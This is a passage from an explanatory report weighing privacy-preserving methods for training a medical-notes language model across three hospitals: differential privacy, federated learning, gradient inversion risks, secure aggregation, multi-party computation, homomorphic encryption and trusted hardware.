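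A model that has not learned a fact may make one up. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles from a title and measured the FactScore, the percentage of claims that the real article supports. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5 and Gemma 3 scored 50.4. Gemma 2, which has twice as many parameters as VaultGemma but the same training data, scored 50.3. GPT-2 scored 39.1, although the articles were written after its training ended.

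Another language model assigned the scores, which often differed from human annotators' judgements. But the annotators also found more unsupported claims with DP. In the better articles from a fine-tuned model, they judged that the source supported 54% of claims without DP and 32% with DP at ε = 16.

These results should worry the hospitals, because they planned to judge their model by its loss. In the fine-tuning experiments, the DP model often had a lower loss than the non-private model on the same topic but made more false statements. A hospital should check whether what the model writes is true, as well as how well it predicts the next word.

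Ramesh and colleagues also tested how often a fact must appear for a DP model to learn it. They trained GPT-2 for 15 passes on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, each appearing 1 to 60 times per pass. Without DP, the pre-trained model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, and with ε of 13 or less, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 900 times in total. The test used only five facts at each frequency, and a larger dataset would allow larger batches and less noise, so 60 is not a general threshold. Still, a model that could not learn a fact from 900 repetitions would be unreliable on rarely mentioned facts, such as rare drug interactions.

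### Larger losses for small groups

Differential privacy (DP) is likely to reduce accuracy most for patients with rare conditions. The model predicts their notes badly, so their gradients tend to be large and clipping shrinks them most. A batch also contains too few of these patients for their gradients to stand out from the noise. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov reported in 2019 that DP affects accuracy unequally, in a paper that Ramesh and colleagues cite.

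Some of this loss follows from the definition of differential privacy. If ε is 0.1 per patient, then ten patients with the same rare disease have a combined ε of 1. Including all ten in the training data can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ, so the model cannot reliably learn much from them. At ε = 2 per patient, the combined ε is 20. That bound is loose enough to allow the model to learn from them, but the noise may still prevent it.

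More noise would better protect the privacy of small groups but make the model less accurate for them. Gary Howarth, who co-wrote the final guidelines, said in NIST's announcement that small groups tend to stand out and may need more noise. The hospitals should therefore measure accuracy separately for rare diseases and minority groups, since an average over 60,000 patients would hide a large loss of accuracy among a few hundred.

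### Private fine-tuning of a public model

Starting from a model already trained on public data avoids much of the accuracy loss from DP. On ImageNet, a standard image classification test, the best DP models trained from scratch reach about 39% accuracy with ε = 8. A model pre-trained on four billion web images and then fine-tuned with DP reached 86.8% with ε = 1. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) report these figures in *Position* but argue against relying on them.

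Tramèr and colleagues point out that the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. People whose details are in the web data get no protection, and the model may repeat what it memorized about them. They may have put those details online for a narrow purpose, or someone else may have posted them without permission. Tramèr and colleagues think that calling such a model "privacy-preserving" could damage public trust in DP.

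Sinha et al. and McKenna et al. accept this objection and use it to argue for DP pre-training. If the hospitals' notes were never in the public data, DP fine-tuning still gives their patients exactly the stated guarantee, whatever the original model memorized about other people. The hospitals can honestly promise their patients that guarantee, but they should not call the whole model private. Tramèr et al. also suggest pre-training on carefully curated data or data that people have agreed to share, though much of the benefit of pre-training currently comes from huge uncurated datasets.

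Their second objection is that the tests overstate how well this method works. Researchers often pre-train on ImageNet and then "privately" learn CIFAR-10, a smaller set of images whose ten categories all appear in ImageNet. Medical notes may have much less in common with the public text used for pre-training.

Ramesh and colleagues' fine-tuning results give this objection some support. They fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on articles written after its pre-training data ended. On AI products that did not exist before that cutoff, fine-tuning without DP raised the FactScore by 4.8 points. With ε = 16 the gain was 0.9 points, and with ε = 8 the score fell by 1.3 points. On science topics, which the pre-training data had probably covered in other texts, the gain was 4.0 points without DP and about 1.5 points with either value of ε. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty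 in the scores, but they suggest that DP fine-tuning is better at drawing out facts a model learned in pre-training than at teaching it new ones.

The software company JetBrains reported a more encouraging result. In *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on the company's own code, using LoRA and ε of about 30. On a measure of text overlap, the DP model kept 92% of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning. It kept 70% when another language model scored the quality. DP lowered the AUC of a membership inference attack from 0.901 to 0.606.

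The non-private model was trained on 8 million examples and the DP model on only 80,000. There is no third model trained on the same 80,000 examples without DP, so it's hard to tell how much of either difference between the two comes from DP. The formal guarantee doesn't help either, because ε = 30 allows almost perfect detection of whether a record was in the training data. The evidence of privacy is that one attack did badly on average, but it may do better on the most exposed records.

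Published results for DP methods can also be unreliable. Bao and Bindschaedler repeated 11 methods for image tasks and got results consistent with all the original papers. When they changed the dataset or the type of model, only seven fully achieved the claimed improvements. The added noise also makes results vary from run to run, so one lucky run can look like an improvement. The hospitals should run their own comparison several times before choosing a method.

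### Synthetic notes

The hospitals could use a DP model to generate synthetic notes and share those instead of the model. Anything computed from a DP result without going back to the original data keeps the same guarantee, a property called post-processing. Other researchers could then train any number of models on the synthetic notes, using ordinary algorithms, with no further privacy loss.

Fine-tuning a text generator with DP-SGD requires the training program to read the private documents. *DP-RFT* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative in which a language model writes synthetic documents and software on the data holder's side computes how similar each one is to every private document. The software clips the similarity scores, adds them up and adds noise. Only the noisy totals leave the data holder, and they serve as a reward that trains the model to write more realistic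 documents.

Xu and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 on 2,000 synthetic abstracts of medical papers and measuring how often it correctly predicted the next token of real ones. With ε = 1, its accuracy was 36.8%, compared with 33.0% for synthetic text from the untrained generator. Fine-tuning GPT-2 directly on the real abstracts with DP did better, at 41.6%. Synthetic text did better for a much smaller model designed for a different task, which reached 13.5% on news articles, compared with 6.9% with direct DP fine-tuning.

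Direct fine-tuning therefore looks like the better choice if the hospitals need only one model and can train it on their own machines. Synthetic notes make more sense if they want to share data with many outside researchers. But Tramèr and colleagues' objection about overlap applies here too. Xu and colleagues' test documents were all public, so the generator may already have been trained on some of them, which could not be true of the hospitals' notes.

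## Training and running models without exposing the data

DP-SGD limits what the finished model reveals, but whoever runs it still needs the notes in readable form. If the three hospitals don't want to give their notes to any one organization, each can train on its own notes and share only the results.

### One round of federated learning

Federated learning repeats the following round, often hundreds of times:

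1. The server sends the current parameters to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own notes for one or more steps.
3. Each hospital returns its update, the difference between its new parameters and the ones it received.
4. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to hospitals with more data, and adds the average to the parameters.

Suppose the hospitals have 30,000, 20,000 and 10,000 patients, and their updates to one parameter are 0.06, 0.03 and −0.06. The server changes that parameter by

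(1/2)·0.06 + (1/3)·0.03 + (1/6)·(−0.06) = 0.03

For a model with a billion parameters at two bytes each, every hospital receives 2 GB and sends 2 GB per round. Using LoRA to train only 5 million parameters reduces this to about 10 MB each way.

This is horizontal federated learning, in which the data holders have the same fields for different people, and it is all the three hospitals need. In vertical federated learning, the holders have different fields for the same people, as a hospital, a pharmacy chain and an insurer might. In the vertical kind, the holders must first work out which people they have in common, ideally without revealing the rest of their lists. Each then runs its part of the model on its own fields and passes on intermediate numbers, which can also leak information.

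### Recovering data from updates

Gradient inversion is the reconstruction of training data from a model update, which can contain enough information to recover the notes it was computed from. The simplest case involves a single neuron in the model's first layer, which multiplies the input by some weights and adds a number called the bias. For one record x, the gradient is c·x for the weights and c for the bias, where c is the same unknown number. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives x. If the server receives gradients of (0.2, 0.3) for the weights and 0.1 for the bias, the record was (2, 3).

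When a model trains on a batch of records, some neurons respond to only one of them. The attack in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) recovers those records first and subtracts their contributions. This leaves other neurons with only one unknown record, so the process can continue. A server that merely observed one gradient recovered 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128. However, the network was untrained and had only two layers, the first of which had exactly the structure the attack needs.

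For other image models, the attacker usually starts with a random image, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the image until that gradient matches the one the attacker observed. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tried this on five modern image classifiers with one image per batch, the easiest case for an attacker. The attack recovered a partly recognizable image from only one model. But they excluded attackers who already have a model of what the images look like. Such knowledge has helped attackers reconstruct medical scans, which resemble each other far more than ordinary photographs do.

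Larger batches generally make inversion harder. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, derive a limit on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the batch size, and find that trained models are harder to attack than untrained ones. *CENSOR* (2025) likewise places most of the danger in the first few passes over the data. Training fewer parameters with LoRA is not a reliable defence. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), an improved attack on image models fine-tuned with LoRA made large gains at batch sizes of 1 and 4 and smaller gains at 16 and 32.

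These results are less reassuring for text, because attacks on language models work even after the model has been trained. Many language models have an input table with one row for each token. If the model uses a separate table for its output, only the input rows for tokens in the batch have a non-zero gradient. The server can therefore see whether any note in the batch contained a particular drug name without reconstructing any sentences.

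In *SOMP*, Li and Li (2026) went on to reconstruct whole texts, attacking a 6-billion-parameter model using film reviews of up to 512 tokens, about the length of the hospitals' notes. With 16 reviews in a batch, their reconstructions scored 76 out of 100 for overlap with the originals, compared with 32 for an earlier attack. They still recovered some meaningful text from batches of 128, and running several local training steps did not remove the leak.

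The attacker can also be another hospital. Each participant receives the parameters before and after a round, so it can calculate the average update and subtract its own share. The attack in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) searches for sentences that fit what remains, subtracts their gradients and searches again. In one test with 128 sentences, the first pass found 51 and later passes found another 49. In a test with 32 email passages, each cut to 48 tokens or fewer, it recovered all the text. Earlier attacks recovered no exact sentences once the number of tokens in an update exceeded the number of values the model uses to represent each token. This attack still recovered up to 80.2% of sentences exactly at up to four times that limit.

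Recovery in their attack fell towards zero as participants added more text to each update. It also dropped sharply when sequences reached 96 tokens, and a third of the sentences the attack accepted at that length were wrong. The attack would probably fail on the hospitals' 500-token notes in large batches. But Li and Li's results show that some attacks work on long texts, so the hospitals should not rely on batch size alone. In Shrikanth and colleagues' tests, clipping the gradients did not reduce recovery, but adding Gaussian noise reduced exact recovery to zero at every noise level they tried.

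Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that the model updates might expose sensitive information, and the providers did not extend the project. Valadi and colleagues cite this case as a warning against judging the risk without testing it, although their tests covered images and the Swedish model used tables of patient data.

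### Secure aggregation

The server needs only the sum of the updates, so the hospitals can hide the individual ones. Suppose three hospitals have the updates 4, 7 and 1 and do all arithmetic modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits. Each pair agrees on a random mask: 5 for the first and second hospitals, 8 for the first and third, and 3 for the second and third. One hospital in each pair adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts it.

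| Hospital | Its number | Masks | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | +5 +8 | 17 |
| Second | 7 | −5 +3 | 5 |
| Third | 1 | −8 −3 | 90 |

The server adds 17, 5 and 90 to get 112, which is 12 modulo 100. This is the correct sum because the masks cancel. The third hospital's 90 alone reveals nothing about its original value, because any value could have produced 90 with different masks. Real systems do the same with every parameter, using much larger numbers and generating the masks from short shared keys.

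If the third hospital loses its connection before sending anything, the server has 17 + 5 = 22, which still includes the masks 8 and 3. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) solves this by having each participant split its key into pieces and give them to the others beforehand, so that any large enough group can rebuild the key. Here the first two hospitals would help the server remove the 8 and 3, leaving 11, the sum of their own numbers.

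But if the third hospital was only slow and its masked value of 90 arrives later, the server can remove the masks and read the actual value of 1. Each participant therefore adds a second, private mask. If a participant drops out, the others help the server remove its pairwise masks; otherwise, they help remove only its private mask. A dishonest server could remove both for the same hospital by telling some participants that the hospital dropped out and others that it didn't. To prevent this, Bonawitz and colleagues' version for malicious servers adds a round in which the participants sign the list of those that remain.

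The protocol adds modest communication overhead. With 1,024 participants and about a million numbers per update, each participant sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. With 16,384 participants and updates 16 times as long, each sends 1.98 times as much.

As with the count of rare-disease patients, two of the three hospitals can still collude to work out the third's number. Even a hospital acting alone learns the sum of the other two numbers. Secure aggregation was designed for thousands of phones, and it hides much less in a group of three.

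The sum can also reveal whether someone's data were included. In *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026), a membership inference attack had an AUC of 0.906 when the coordinator saw each institution's results and 0.609 when it saw only their sum. Without secure aggregation, the AUC was 0.61 with 130 donors per institution and 0.98 with 20, so small hospitals have the most to gain from secure aggregation.

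*Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Ngo, Östman and colleagues, 2024) applies a stricter test, in which the server knows two updates that a participant might have sent and must decide from the sum which one it was. The other participants' updates act as noise, but they hide an update poorly when it contains many numbers, because the server can use each number as evidence. The server could often tell the two apart after a single round. The test uses a pair of updates that are especially easy to distinguish, but a privacy guarantee has to cover this worst case. Secure aggregation also leaves the final model unchanged, so users can still extract whatever it memorized.

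### Who adds the noise

The hospitals can add DP to federated learning in three ways. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise that the sum of n updates needs:

- The server adds all the noise, so the total is s, but the hospitals must trust the server with the exact sum.
- Each hospital adds noise of size s before sending its update. They need not trust the server, but the total grows to s·√n.
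- Each hospital adds s/√n and they use secure aggregation, so the server sees only a sum with total noise s.

The second option has 100 times as much noise as the first for 10,000 phones, which makes the third very attractive, but only 1.7 times as much for three hospitals. The third option also fails if two hospitals collude, since they can subtract their own noise and leave only s/√3. To protect against that, each hospital must add the full s, as in the second option.

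Clipping has to match the privacy unit. Phone systems usually clip each phone's whole update, because one phone normally belongs to one person. Doing the same to a hospital's update would hide whether the entire hospital took part, and with only three participants the model would learn almost nothing. Each hospital should instead clip each patient's gradient during local training. A patient treated at two hospitals then contributes twice, so the consortium must either find such patients or accept up to double the ε for them.

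The best-known deployment is Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, whose next-word prediction models are trained on what people type while the text stays on their phones. Each phone clips its update, and the server adds the noise. In 2024 Google reported that more than 30 of these models had privacy guarantees with δ = 10⁻¹⁰ and ε between 0.994 and 13.69, each covering all the data from one device. The guarantee is strong at the low end and very weak at the high end. Google had also trained two of the models with secure aggregation. For the others, users had to trust Google's server to discard their individual updates.

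### Computing on secret shares

Secure multi-party computation can hide even the sum of the updates and every intermediate step. Each hospital splits its number into random shares, keeps one and gives one to each partner. The first hospital might split 4 into 61, 25 and 18, which add up to 104, or 4 modulo 100. Someone with only two of these shares can learn nothing about the 4 from them.

Addition is nearly free. To add two secret numbers, each party adds its shares of them, without sending any messages. Multiplication is harder because it requires multiplying shares that different parties hold. The usual solution uses shares of two random numbers, a and b, and their product, which the parties prepare beforehand. To multiply x and y, they reveal only d = x − a and e = y − b and then use

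x·y = a·b + d·b + e·a + d·e

With x = 4, y = 7, a = 10 and b = 20, d is −6 and e is −13, and the formula gives 200 − 120 − 130 + 78 = 28. The revealed values are useless to anyone who doesn't know a and b. However, every multiplication uses fresh random numbers and requires an exchange of messages.

Non-linear steps, such as comparing numbers and computing exponentials, are the slowest. A language model performs them repeatedly, and a protocol must build each one from many multiplications or from operations on individual bits. The parties must repeatedly wait for one another's messages, so a slow network can delay the computation more than a slow processor.

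*BumbleBee* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports about 14 minutes to generate one token with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, using two parties with ordinary processors. At that rate, a 100-token reply would take about 23 hours, while a single GPU without this protection produces it in a few seconds. Three parties can work faster. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports about 200 seconds and 1.8 GB of traffic for one token after an eight-token prompt. GPUs and more advance preparation can reduce the time to under a minute, but training would still be impractical for the hospitals because it also has to compute gradients and process 150 million tokens in every pass.

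These systems assume semi-honest parties. A malicious party could change the result unnoticed by adding 1 to its share. Protocols that withstand malicious parties attach a secret check value to every share, which catches such changes but requires more computation and traffic. Every protocol also assumes a limit on collusion. PUMA keeps data private only if no two of its three parties pool their shares.

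### Computing on encrypted data

With homomorphic encryption, a hospital encrypts a note and sends it to a server. The server runs the model on the encrypted note and returns an encrypted answer that only the hospital can decrypt. This requires no second computing party that might collude and no constant exchange of messages, but the server must do much more computation. Encrypted numbers are far larger than ordinary ones, and each operation adds a little error, so the server must regularly run a slow procedure to remove it. The server must also replace non-linear steps with approximations built from additions and multiplications.

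*THOR* (Moon, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) took about 10 minutes on one GPU to process 128 encrypted tokens with BERT-base, a 110-million-parameter model that classifies text rather than generating it. Without encryption, a GPU takes a few thousandths of a second. Encryption alone doesn't prove that the server ran the right model, so a malicious server could return a wrong answer. For joint training, the hospitals would also need to split the decryption key among themselves, since anyone with the whole key could read everything.

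### Protected hardware

A trusted execution environment runs an ordinary program at nearly its normal speed. The processor encrypts the program's memory and blocks access by other software, including the cloud operator's, so the data is readable only inside the environment.

Before sending any notes, a hospital needs to know what is running there. Remote attestation provides this proof:

1. When the environment starts, the chip computes a short fingerprint of the software it loads.
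2. The chip signs the fingerprint with a key that its maker has certified.
3. The hospital checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it approved.
4. If they match, the hospital sends its notes, encrypted so that only this environment can read them.

Attestation proves which program is running, but someone must still check that the program is safe, for example that it doesn't write patients' notes to a log file.

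*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss in throughput when Nvidia's H100 GPUs ran in confidential-computing mode, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs. Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting data moving to and from the GPU. Nvidia says that its newer Blackwell chips run at nearly full speed in this mode. Training on many GPUs moves more data between chips, so the hospitals should measure the slowdown for training separately.

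Large companies already use similar designs to answer requests from phones. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, runs on servers with Apple's own chips. Apple publishes the server software for outside researchers to inspect, and an iPhone sends a request only to servers that can prove they are running a published version. Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips in protected environments, for features such as summaries of voice recordings. Both services are meant to hide requests even from the company that runs them. A service like this would protect what the hospitals' doctors type into the finished model.

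The hardware is weaker against someone with physical access to it. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that used inexpensive equipment connected to a server's memory. Together they affected protected environments on Intel and AMD processors. Some also extracted the keys used for attestation, which would let an attacker pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. Intel and AMD replied that they do not claim these products prevent physical attacks. That is a serious gap for the hospitals, because the cloud operator they want to exclude has physical access to the machines.

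### The hospitals' options

| Method | What it hides | From whom | Whom the hospitals must still trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | The notes, unless someone inverts the updates | Server and other hospitals | The server and partners not to attack the updates | 2 GB each way per hospital per round for a billion parameters, or about 10 MB with LoRA |
| Federated learning with secure aggregation | Each hospital's update | Server and its cloud operator | The other two hospitals not to collude | Less than twice the upload traffic in published tests |
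| Federated learning with patient-level DP, with noise added by each hospital | Each patient's influence, up to a stated limit | Everyone outside the patient's own hospital, including users of the finished model | Each hospital to clip and add noise correctly | Lower utility, with 1.7 times the noise of a trusted server |
| Secure multi-party computation | Inputs and all intermediate results | The computing parties | Enough parties not to collude, and to follow the protocol unless it withstands malicious ones | About 3 to 14 minutes per token on ordinary processors, and gigabytes of traffic |
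| Homomorphic encryption | Inputs and answers | The server doing the computation | Whoever holds the key, and the server to run the right model | About 10 minutes for 128 tokens with a small model |
| Trusted execution environment | Notes and computation | Cloud staff without physical access | The chipmaker, whoever checked the program, and anyone who can touch the machine | 4–8% lower throughput on H100 GPUs |
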